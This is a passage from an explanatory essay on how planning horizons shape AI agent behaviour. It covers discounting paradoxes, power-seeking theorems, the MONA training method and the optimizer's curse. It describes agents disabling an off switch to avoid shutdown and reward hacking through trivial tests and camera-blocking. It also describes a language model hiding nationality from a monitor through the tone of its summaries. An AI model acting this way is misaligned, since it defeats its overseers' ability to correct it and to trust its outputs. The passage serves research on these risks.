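Engineers often prevent such delays by adding a cost or a constraint on the final state of each plan, but designing one requires knowing the best long-run behaviour in advance. Schwenkel and colleagues instead reduce the weights on each step's cost linearly across the horizon. With three steps the weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, so the total cost is 1.5 for entering now and 1.67 for waiting. Under fairly standard technical conditions, they prove that the long-run average cost gets as close to the optimum as desired if the horizon is long enough. For another class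 of controllers, *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (2026) proves that the cost under replanning is at most a fixed multiple of the optimum, with a tighter limit at longer horizons. Endless delay is thus a risk with particular reward structures, and a designer can sometimes rule it out.

In an extreme example from *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), an agent can stop at any step and collect a single reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent with a two-step horizon always finds that stopping at the next step earns more than stopping now, so it never stops and collects nothing. The same happens with any longer fixed horizon, while an agent that counts only the present step stops immediately and earns 1/2. An agent that discounts rewards by a factor of γ = 0.9 per step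 values stopping at each of the first four steps at 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583, so it plans to stop at the third step and does.

Lattimore and Hutter add that serious problems of this kind seem rare in game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth, presumably because few games have rewards like these.

### Discounting that undoes the plan

The two-step agent abandons its plan every time, although it learns nothing new. Its moving horizon in effect discounts rewards with weights 1, 1, 0, 0, …, and most ways of discounting allow such reversals.

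The best-known case is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t days away the weight 1/(1 + κt). Lattimore and Hutter mention people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but change their minds when the $100 is available today. With κ = 0.2, the formula reproduces this:

| When the agent compares | $100 on day 30 | $110 on day 31 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100/7 = 14.3 | 110/7.2 = 15.3 | $110 |
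| Day 25 | 100/2 = 50 | 110/2.2 = 50 | Tie |
| Day 30 | 100 | 110/1.2 = 91.7 | $100 |

An exponential discounter compares 100 with 110γ on every one of those days, so it never changes its mind.

Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that, among rules whose weights depend only on the delay, only exponential discounting guarantees that the ranking of the remaining plans stays the same as time passes. Let the weights be d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on. After one step, the rewards that had weights d₁, d₂, d₃ have weights d₀, d₁, d₂. The ranking is sure to stay the same only if every weight has grown by the same factor, so each weight must be a fixed fraction γ of the one before.

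Lattimore and Hutter extend the result to weights that also depend on the agent's age. The agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if its weights on the remaining steps stay in the same proportions as it gets older. This is true of an agent that counts every reward equally up to a fixed retirement date, but not of one that always looks ten steps ahead. It is also not true of an agent that discounts exponentially at a rate that changes, the case studied in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023). If γ falls from 0.95 to 0.75 before the money is due, the $110 is worth $104.50 compared with the $100 when the agent makes its plan, but only $82.50 when it has to choose. Lattimore and Hutter also prove a limit on the loss from inconsistent weights, which shrinks as the weights get closer to consistent ones, so rounding errors in γ do little harm.

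Present bias is a simpler departure, in which the agent inflates immediate effort or losses by a factor b and treats all later ones alike. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, apply it to the economist George Akerlof's story of how he kept putting off posting a parcel. Posting takes effort c, and each day of delay adds a loss of x. Posting today feels worse than posting tomorrow by (b−1)c − x. If c = 10, x = 1 and b = 1.2, the difference is 2 − 1 = 1, so each day the agent decides to post the parcel the next day.

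Present bias can also make an agent start a project it never finishes. In another of Kleinberg and Oren's examples, a project's first step has a cost of 1, its second step has a cost of 4, and completing it earns a reward of 7. The agent halves any cost or reward that isn't immediate. At the start, it values the costs at 1 + 2 = 3 and the reward at 3.5, so it begins. At the second step, it values the remaining cost at 4 and the reward still at 3.5, so it quits with a cost of 1 and no reward.

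These agents wrongly assume that they will follow their plans. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) treats time inconsistency as a planning mistake, in which the agent mispredicts its own actions. An agent that predicts them correctly can treat its later selves as other players in a game, and Lattimore and Hutter show that a rational policy then exists. In their stopping example, the two-step agent should go on only if it expects to stop at the next step. Its policy therefore alternates between stopping and going on, so it stops at the first or second step and earns 1/2 or 2/3 instead of nothing. An agent that predicts its own actions correctly may also give up some reward to bind itself in advance.

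### Where people stop looking

People can't follow every branch of a long plan either, and where they stop seems to depend on what they find along the way. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) taught 46 volunteers a map of six states, with two possible moves from each. Every move had a known reward in pence: +140, +20, −20 or a large loss of 140, 100 or 70, depending on the volunteer's group. The volunteers then planned sequences of two to eight moves to earn as much as possible.

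The size of the large loss affected how much reward a person could miss by not thinking past it. In the 140 group they missed none, because at least one of the best sequences always avoided the loss. In the other two groups, the best sequence sometimes went through the large loss to reach the +140 behind it. In one three-move problem with a loss of 70, that sequence earned 50 in total, while the best sequence that avoided the loss lost 20.

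Volunteers in the 70 group took the loss in this problem. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move sequence, they tended to avoid the loss and missed the gain. So people seem to stop looking past large losses mainly when they have a lot to work out.

To test this explanation, Huys and colleagues fitted several models to the choices. A model that searched every sequence to the end predicted 77% of them, and the best model predicted 91%. In the best model, people could stop searching at any move, with a separate probability of stopping after a large loss, and they were drawn to states that had yielded high rewards in the past. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere. A discount factor can be read as the probability of continuing the search, so these volunteers in effect discounted outcomes more steeply when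 they lay beyond a large loss.

The evidence that the volunteers stopped searching remained after allowing for a simpler explanation, that losses hurt more than equal gains please. The volunteers did weigh large losses about 1.4 times as heavily as large gains. The estimated probabilities of stopping were similar in all three groups, so the volunteers did not stop less often when it cost them money. Huys and colleagues take this as a sign that stopping was a reflex, not a calculated way to save effort.

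## Does a long horizon lead the agent to gather power?

Agents with very different rewards may find the same early steps useful if they add up rewards over a long future. Money and computing power help with many tasks, keeping options open lets an agent pick the best one later, and an agent usually earns no more reward after it is shut down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. He argued that many intelligent agents would probably try to survive, keep their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources and technology, because doing so helps with a wide range of final goals.

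### When does it pay to disable an off switch?

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step, and its operator will switch it off after step 5. The robot can disable the switch and keep working, but doing so loses it 4 units of reward. If it looks h ≥ 5 steps ahead from the start, it expects 5 from leaving the switch alone and h − 4 from disabling it, so disabling gives more reward only if h is at least 10. With a discount factor γ, disabling the switch at the start gives more reward if γ⁵/(1−γ) is more than 4, which requires a γ above about 0.873, or an effective horizon above about 8 steps.

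A shorter horizon is enough if the robot can wait. At step 5 it compares the single remaining reward of 1 with h − 4, which is larger once the horizon h reaches 6. A robot that replans with a horizon of 6 leaves the switch alone at first, then disables it just before the shutdown.

The rewards matter as much as the horizon. If the robot is rewarded only for a delivery that it will finish by step 4, disabling the switch subtracts 4 from its total reward and adds nothing, however far ahead it looks. If every step of work subtracts 1, its total reward is higher when the operator switches it off sooner.

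### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what the best policies for most reward functions have in common. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ].

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V*(s) is the highest expected discounted return from s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can't control. The factor in front stops the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

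For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a hall and then settle forever in any of the n rooms leading off it. Every place, including the shutdown state, has a random reward per step between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. The hall has a power of n/(n+1), the average of the highest of n random rewards, because the agent can pick the best room.

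The probability that the hall is the better choice depends on γ. Shutting down earns R_off at every step, while going into the hall earns R_hall once and R_best at every step after that. Multiplied by 1−γ, the two returns are R_off and (1−γ)R_hall + γR_best, so the hall is better with probability (1−γ)/2 + γn/(n+1).

| Rooms | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
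| 2 | 50% | 58% | 65% | 67% |
| 9 | 50% | 70% | 86% | 90% |
| 999 | 50% | 75% | 95% | 99.9% |

When γ = 0, the agent ignores rewards beyond the hall, so the number of rooms doesn't affect its choice. With a long horizon and many rooms, it almost always stays on.

Turner and colleagues' theorem relies on symmetry, so rewards don't have to be independent or uniform. For example, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the shutdown state and two rooms in six ways. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward shuts down in the two cases where shutdown has the 3, and stays on in the other four. With other sets of rewards too, whenever shutdown is best, swapping its reward with a room's makes that room best instead, so at least as many rearrangements favour staying on as favour shutting down. This is the theorem's sense of "most" reward functions.

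In the game Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leads to a single game-over state, while the other moves let the player reach thousands of states and stay there. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise average reward, the limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues also prove a version for every γ, but that version requires one action's options to contain an exact copy of the other's. The hall doesn't meet this condition, because the agent needs an extra step to reach a room.

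An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be the best one. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" gives an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the second is best with probability 2/3, because seeking the extra power is a detour for most rewards. The paper cautions that its results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, and it leaves open when power-seeking takes power away from others.

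### Does it matter how the rewards are sampled?

The theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, including many that no designer would choose. If the agent cared only about whether it was on, all 999 rooms would share the same random reward, and the chance that it stays on would drop from 99.9% to 50%. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but add that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

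Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* models an agent's desires by assigning a random value to each complete way the world could go, including what the agent does along the way, whereas Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might then dislike interrupting its work to gather resources. In any single decision between two options, an agent with such random desires is equally likely to favour either one.

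Gallow does find three biases. With three or more options, the agent is more likely to choose one that leaves less up to chance, because an option with many possible outcomes gets an average of many random values and so rarely scores highest. The agent also tends to preserve its desires and to choose actions that give it more choices later. The last bias agrees with the hall example, but Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. If a new agent would disrupt the world greatly, its survival might even leave more up to chance than its shutdown would.

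Gallow also distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one because it takes time and they might fail. Similarly, the robot would benefit from an already disabled switch at any horizon beyond 5 steps, but at the start, disabling it is worthwhile only if the horizon is at least 10 steps.

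*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow without assuming any distribution over goals. It derives an incentive to avoid human override from premises about the agent's persistence, whatever the agent's goal. But it concedes that we can't predict what the agent will do without knowing how strong the incentive is. In the robot example, the prediction depends on the cost of 4.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but argues that it may predict little, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power. For instance, whether money or a laboratory would give a scientist more power may depend on the scientist's goals. Tarsney expects the idea to predict more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal.

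### Does the argument apply to trained agents?

Real agents are rarely optimal, and training doesn't pick their goals at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that the argument doesn't need optimal agents, as long as changing a setting, such as the agent's goal, can redirect its choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. For example, a rule could take a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and choose A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. The rule doesn't maximise anything, but five of the six settings lead to B. The result doesn't cover a rule that always chooses A.

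*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) deals with how training affects power-seeking. Suppose a trained agent meets a new situation in which people may shut it down. Many reward functions fit its training equally well but differ in the new situation. For example, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to doesn't change any reward it received in training.

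These swaps favour staying on if the discount factor is high enough, because the agent can collect the shutdown reward only once. Suppose γ = 0.9, shutdown earns 4 once, and work earns 0.3 per step. Work is worth 0.3/(1−0.9) = 3, so the agent shuts down. After a swap, work earns 4 per step and is worth 40, while shutdown earns 0.3, so the agent keeps working. But if work starts at 1 per step, the agent prefers work both before the swap (10 against 4) and after it (40 against 1). With γ = 0, each swap would reverse the choice.

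This answers the objection that training rules out most reward functions, but not the objection about sampling. Answering the second would require an estimate of how likely training is to produce each reward function it doesn't rule out.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) argues that training on long tasks rewards planning, so a network may come to represent goals internally and plan towards them. These goals can differ from the intended ones. In one experiment the paper cites, an agent that had learned to open boxes with keys kept collecting keys when there were far more keys than boxes. The paper suggests that a more capable agent with a wrong goal might acquire resources and avoid shutdown, and hide this during testing.

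Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that such examples involve very simple systems, and that broader training should make such errors less likely. Thorstad also argues that a power-seeking agent would cause a catastrophe only if it sought enough power to disempower humanity permanently and cared too little about the harm to stop. Similarly, most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it even if they could get away with it.

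As part of the argument, Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. When Thorstad asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it said it would not. This is fairly weak evidence, because a model can reject a plan in conversation and still take harmful steps while carrying out a long task.

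### Training on one step at a time

If long horizons create these incentives, a designer could shorten the horizon. A robot that counts only the next reward earns 1 by leaving the off switch alone and 1 − 4 = −3 by disabling it, so it leaves the switch alone. But it would also neglect any useful task whose reward comes only after several steps.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the benefit of a short horizon without this loss. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains an agent to maximise

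r_I + r_A

at each step, where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Training gives the agent no credit for later rewards. The robot would therefore disable its switch only if the overseer's approval of doing so exceeded its approval of carrying on normally by more than 4.

The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of steps that its designer would not want. In three environments, Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits each step with later rewards.

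In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The experimenters had told it to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. A second model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing one trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list already in order, then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list and did better on hidden tests, though the agent's measured reward was lower.

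The second environment tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. A language model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. Each right answer earned +1 and each wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

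The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the ordinary agent scored higher. The ordinary agent had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones, and it used these descriptions to make its decisions without alerting the monitor. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

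The third environment was a small grid in which the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both for twice the reward. Agents with a one-step horizon, guided by accurate approval, pushed in one box, while those with longer horizons learned to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the published results for neural-network agents, those trained ordinarily blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes and those trained with MONA never did. MONA agents did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

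When blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could have a longer horizon without learning to block it. A designer could in principle choose a horizon slightly too short for the harmful plan, but would rarely know how many steps that plan takes.

### What does the short horizon cost?

In theory, MONA does not have to lose any performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it finds the best policy if the overseer's approval equals the true value of what follows under that policy. If approval instead equals the value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

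The agent misses good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which expert players at first took for a mistake. An overseer would probably have given it little approval, so a MONA agent would have had trouble learning it. Because of this drawback, they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones.

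MONA also doesn't stop an agent from cheating within one step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. MONA removes the reward for multi-step hacks, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent has no long-term aims, because the agent may have acquired them elsewhere in its training.

### Does foresight return through the overseer?

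The overseer's approval reintroduces long-term planning, but ideally only planning the overseer understands. If the overseer thinks gathering resources is a good idea, the agent learns to gather them.

The danger grows when approval depends on actual outcomes. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a separate, fixed model that read the agent's summaries. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which led the fixed model to make better-scoring decisions. Multi-step reward hacking returned even though the agent was still maximising one step at a time.

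Farquhar and colleagues order the ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest but most restrictive, the overseer judges whether an action would help the overseer's own plan. They expect that it will often be better for the overseer to predict, without seeing the result, how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. At the other extreme, the overseer waits until the episode ends and bases approval on the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

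Asking a better forecaster doesn't necessarily help. Traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that the designer would object. The overseer would then unknowingly approve the hack.

Approval also has to be informative. In the camera environment, agents without any approval needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but they avoided the hack better than agents with very noisy approval.

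Heath tested approval from learned classifiers, which estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour or to the hack. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most settings only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack, so the result doesn't show whether learned approval would remain safe once the agent became competent.

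## Why does the chosen plan tend to do worse than predicted?

An agent with a learned world model can only estimate each plan's expected return, and it carries out the plan with the highest estimate. On average, that plan does worse than its estimate, even if the agent doesn't overestimate plans in general. A plan can have the highest estimate because it is good or because the agent has overestimated it, and usually both contribute. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

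In their simplest case, three options are all worth 0. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that each is right on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate of an option picked in advance averages 0, but the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Someone who takes the option with the highest estimate therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets 0.

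Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves the general result in a few lines. Let v be a plan's true expected return and e its estimate. Let a be the plan with the highest estimate and b the plan that is truly best. Then

e_a − v_a ≥ e_a − v_b ≥ e_b − v_b.

The left-hand inequality holds because b is truly at least as good as a, and the right-hand one holds because a's estimate is at least as high as b's. The errors don't affect which plan is truly best, so e_b − v_b averages 0. The disappointment, e_a − v_a, therefore averages 0 or more, and the average is above 0 if errors ever make another plan's estimate higher than b's. The errors don't have to be normal, independent or equal in size.

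### How the effect grows with search

The more plans an agent compares, the more likely it is that at least one estimate is far too high. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average of the largest of n independent normal errors, in standard deviations:

(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

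If all the plans were equally good, the chosen plan's estimate would be too high by an average of 1.54 standard deviations with 10 plans, 2.50 with 100 and 4.87 with a million. An agent with four possible actions at each step has about a million ten-step plans (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576).

The overestimate grows slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of plans. Each extra step multiplies the number of plans by four, so the overestimate grows roughly with the square root of the search depth. At twenty steps there are about a trillion plans, but the overestimate is only about 7.

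These figures are probably too high for most planners, because similar plans tend to share errors. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say 1. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate is too high by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average. If the two estimates always have the same error, the chosen option's estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so its average error is 0.

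Two plans that differ only in their last step share the model's errors about every earlier step. Suppose errors common to all plans make up 90% of the error variance. Only the other 10%, with a standard deviation of 0.32, can affect the ranking. The best-looking of a million equally good plans is then overestimated by 4.87 × 0.32 = 1.54, as much as the best of ten plans with independent errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every estimate is off by the same constant and the ranking stays correct.

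Averaging over chance events doesn't remove the overestimate. Suppose chance will put the agent in one of 1,000 situations, and in each it will choose between two equally good actions whose estimated values have independent errors with standard deviation 1. The higher estimate is 0.56 too high on average in every situation, so the average over all 1,000 is also 0.56 too high. Gelman (2026) describes this problem in decision trees, which alternate between choosing and averaging, in a post also titled *The optimizer's curse*. A planner that works backwards with the Bellman equation also alternates between choosing and averaging, and it carries the overestimate from later choices into its estimates for earlier ones.

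### Disappointment is not the same as a bad choice

Gelman points out that the curse is an error in the estimate, and the decision itself may be perfectly good. For example, if three options are all worth 0, the agent loses nothing whichever one it chooses.

Smith and Winkler also looked at three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with errors of standard deviation 1. Their original figures for the disappointment were too low, so the table uses the corrected ones from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*. The last column shows the regret, which is how much less the chosen option is worth than the best one, on average.

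| Separation Δ | Chance of choosing the best | Disappointment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any choice is best | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |

As the gap in value between the options grows, disappointment falls steadily, while regret rises and then falls. When the gap is small, the agent often picks the wrong option but loses little by it. A larger gap makes each mistake worse, but mistakes eventually become rare enough that regret falls.

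Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) show in *Valuing Winners* that disappointment equals regret plus the amount by which the top estimate exceeds the true value of the best option. At a separation of 1, regret is 0.32 and the excess is 0.22, so disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler's uncorrected figure for that separation was 0.22, so their first simulation seems to have compared the top estimate with the value of the best option instead of the chosen one.

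An agent can correct the overestimate by estimating the chosen plan's reward again with fresh data. If it reuses the model it chose the plan with, it repeats the error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which every policy does equally well, yet the estimated model predicts a gain from the policy chosen with it. But data held back for a second estimate can't be used to choose the plan. In Berman and colleagues' simulations of experiments with two treatments, uncorrected estimates were best for choosing between the treatments, although other methods often predicted the winner's result better.

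### When some estimates are less reliable than others

If all errors are independent and equally large, and the agent has no other reason to favour any plan, the plan with the highest estimate is still the best choice. It may not be when some estimates are much noisier than others, because the noisiest estimates then account for most of the very high ones.

A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label of 50. The other nine have labels that may be off by up to 19 either way, and the highest reads 60. Each of the nine holds 45 coins, so someone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

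*Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) discusses a rule that subtracts a fixed multiple c of each estimate's error standard deviation before ranking. Suppose one plan has an estimate of 10 with an error standard deviation of 3, and another has an estimate of 6 with an error standard deviation of 1. The rule picks the second plan whenever c is above 2, but it is hard to know what c should be.

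### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, which is what the agent would expect of a plan before estimating its return. If true values and errors are both normal, Bayes' rule gives

corrected estimate = m + (e − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²),

where m is the prior mean, τ² the variance of true values across plans and σ² the variance of the error. The correction pulls every estimate towards m, and it pulls noisier estimates further. With m = 0 and τ² = 1, the two plans above change places:

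| Estimate | Error variance | Share kept | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1/10 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1/2 | 3 |

If all the estimates have the same error variance, the correction shrinks them by the same proportion, so the agent chooses the same plan but expects less from it. For three plans with τ² = σ² = 1, the highest estimate averages 1.20 before correction and 0.60 after. The chosen plan's true value also averages 0.60.

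The correction removes the curse because each corrected estimate is the plan's average true value given all the estimates the agent has seen. The agent uses those same estimates to choose, so knowing which plan it chose adds no information about the errors.

Neyman (2023), in *How Much Do You Believe Your Results?*, imagines trials of 2,000 health treatments whose true quality has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 in half the trials and 3 in the other half. The highest score among the noisy trials averages about 10.2, but the expected true quality of that treatment is only 1.0. The highest score among the precise trials averages about 4.6, with an expected true quality of 2.3. Someone who picks the highest raw score, without correcting for noise, will almost always choose a treatment from a noisy trial and give up more than half of the available benefit.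 Even if the treatments in the noisy trials were better by one standard deviation on average, the most promising treatment would still probably come from a precise trial.

### What if the prior or the error sizes are wrong?

Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian correction needs someone to supply these probabilities. If the agent assumes that true values vary more than they do, it corrects too little, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that part of the disappointment then remains. In the two-plan example, the agent goes back to the noisy plan if it sets τ² above 11. If it sets τ² too low, it dismisses good plans as flukes.

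The agent can calculate τ² from its estimates, because their variance is the sum of τ² and σ². If the estimates have a variance of 10 and the errors a variance of 9, the true values must have a variance of 1. But this only works if the agent knows how large its errors are. If it wrongly believes σ² is 1, it will conclude that τ² is 9 and correct an estimate of 10 to 9 instead of 1.

When an agent doesn't know which estimates are noisy, an option with a higher estimate can even be worse on average. Suppose Neyman's 2,000 trials come without labels, so that each is equally likely to be precise or noisy. Treatments with a score of 2.5 then have an average true quality of 0.64, while those with a score of 4.5 average only 0.52, because the higher score probably comes from a noisy trial. At scores above that, average quality rises again, reaching 1.0 at a score of 10. Neyman also tried a version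 in which a trial's noise had no upper limit. Average quality was then highest at a score of about 2.8 and lower at every score above it.

### Errors with heavy tails

Some errors are usually modest but occasionally enormous. Their distribution is called heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that if the chance of an error above t falls like e^(−t^θ), with θ below 1, the largest of n errors grows like (log n)^(1/θ). With θ = 1/2, the largest error averages 1.8 standard deviations for 10 plans, 5.9 for 100 and 46 for a million. If the errors are normally distributed, the average for a million plans is 4.87.

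Searching harder for a high-scoring plan may bring almost no real gain. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider an agent that picks at random from the plans scoring above a cut-off, where each score is the plan's true value plus an independent error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value of the selected plans approaches the average for all plans as the cut-off rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

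The next table shows this calculation for true values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The normal error also has a standard deviation of 1. The heavy-tailed error is never negative and exceeds t with probability e^(−√t).

| Cut-off | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.05 |

A plan can pass the cut-off because of high value, a large error or a combination of the two. With a cut-off of 10 and normal errors, a plan worth 1 is about 15,000 times as likely to pass as a plan worth 0, so selection strongly favours better plans. With the heavy-tailed error, the plan worth 1 is only 18% more likely to pass. In that case nearly every plan that passes does so because of one huge error, and such errors are as common among poor plans as among good ones.

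The result depends on which tail is heavier. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the value of the selected plans grows without limit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier account of the same work, adds that if true value has a much heavier tail than the error, strong selection favors plans almost entirely for their true value. It also states that with independent errors, selection never does worse on average than picking a plan at random. The optimizer's curse alone therefore doesn't show that exhaustive search ends in disaster.

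Whether real errors have heavy tails is an open question. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are networks trained to score a language model's answers. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal, and a search for high-scoring text found no extreme scores. One test on random text was ambiguous. Overall, the results suggest that the errors have light tails, but the experiment measured scores rather than errors, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

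The weakest assumption is probably that errors are independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors average 0 at every level of true value, but only plans with a true value between −1 and 1 have any error, which is normally distributed. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre plans. As the score needed to pass rises, the average true value of the plans that pass approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because plans near 1 need the smallest error to pass. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects more generally that errors are unlike independent noise, because a score usually tracks true value in familiar situations but can lose all connection with it elsewhere.

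## How does a planner come to exploit errors in its model?

In the delivery example, the short route has an expected return of 9 − 25p, where p is the chance of losing the parcel. This is higher than the long route's 3 only when p is below 0.24. Suppose p is 0.20 in the agent's model but 0.30 in reality. The agent takes the short route expecting 4 but gets 1.5 on average, half of what the long route would have earned.

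Not every error makes the agent choose the worse route. If the true p were 0.23, the agent would again be too optimistic, expecting 4 and getting 3.25, but it would still pick the better route. If the true p were 0.25, it would pick the worse route and get 0.25 less per trip than on the other route.

A pessimistic error is harder to notice. If the model puts p at 0.30 and the truth is 0.20, the agent takes the long route, gets the 3 it expected and misses the 4 it would have averaged on the short route. Its own deliveries never correct the mistake, because it never uses the short route. An optimistic error leads the agent to choose the very plan the model overrates. As with the optimizer's curse, comparing more plans makes the agent more likely to choose such a plan. Unless the agent updates p, it also repeats the optimistic mistake on every trip and gives up about 150 over 100 deliveries.

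### How errors build up along a path

A planner looks several steps ahead by feeding each of the model's predictions back in as the next starting state. If each prediction has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 50-step path has only a 61% chance of being entirely correct. If the chance of error is 5%, that drops to 8%.

This assumes the model predicts as well from its own output as from real states. It often doesn't, because a wrong prediction can be a state that never occurs, so the training data contain nothing like it. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) gives an example from a simple video game. A spaceship fires bullets at three targets. Each bullet subtracts 1 from the reward, a hit adds 10, and hitting a target's bullseye adds another 10. The bullseyes move back and forth, but the model's input is only the current image, so when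 a bullseye is in the middle, the model can't predict which way it will move next. The model can predict everything else perfectly.

This flaw makes even the model with the lowest possible one-step error useless for planning, although the agent could earn plenty of reward without aiming for the bullseyes. Once the model mispredicts a bullseye, the predicted image is unlike any real one, so the next prediction contains more errors, and within a few steps the targets tend to vanish from the predictions. A second model makes the same one-step errors on real images but recovers from them, because its predictions stay reasonable even when the image it starts from is wrong.

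Talvitie proves a limit on the error in a policy's predicted return that reflects this difference:

error ≤ M × (d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …),

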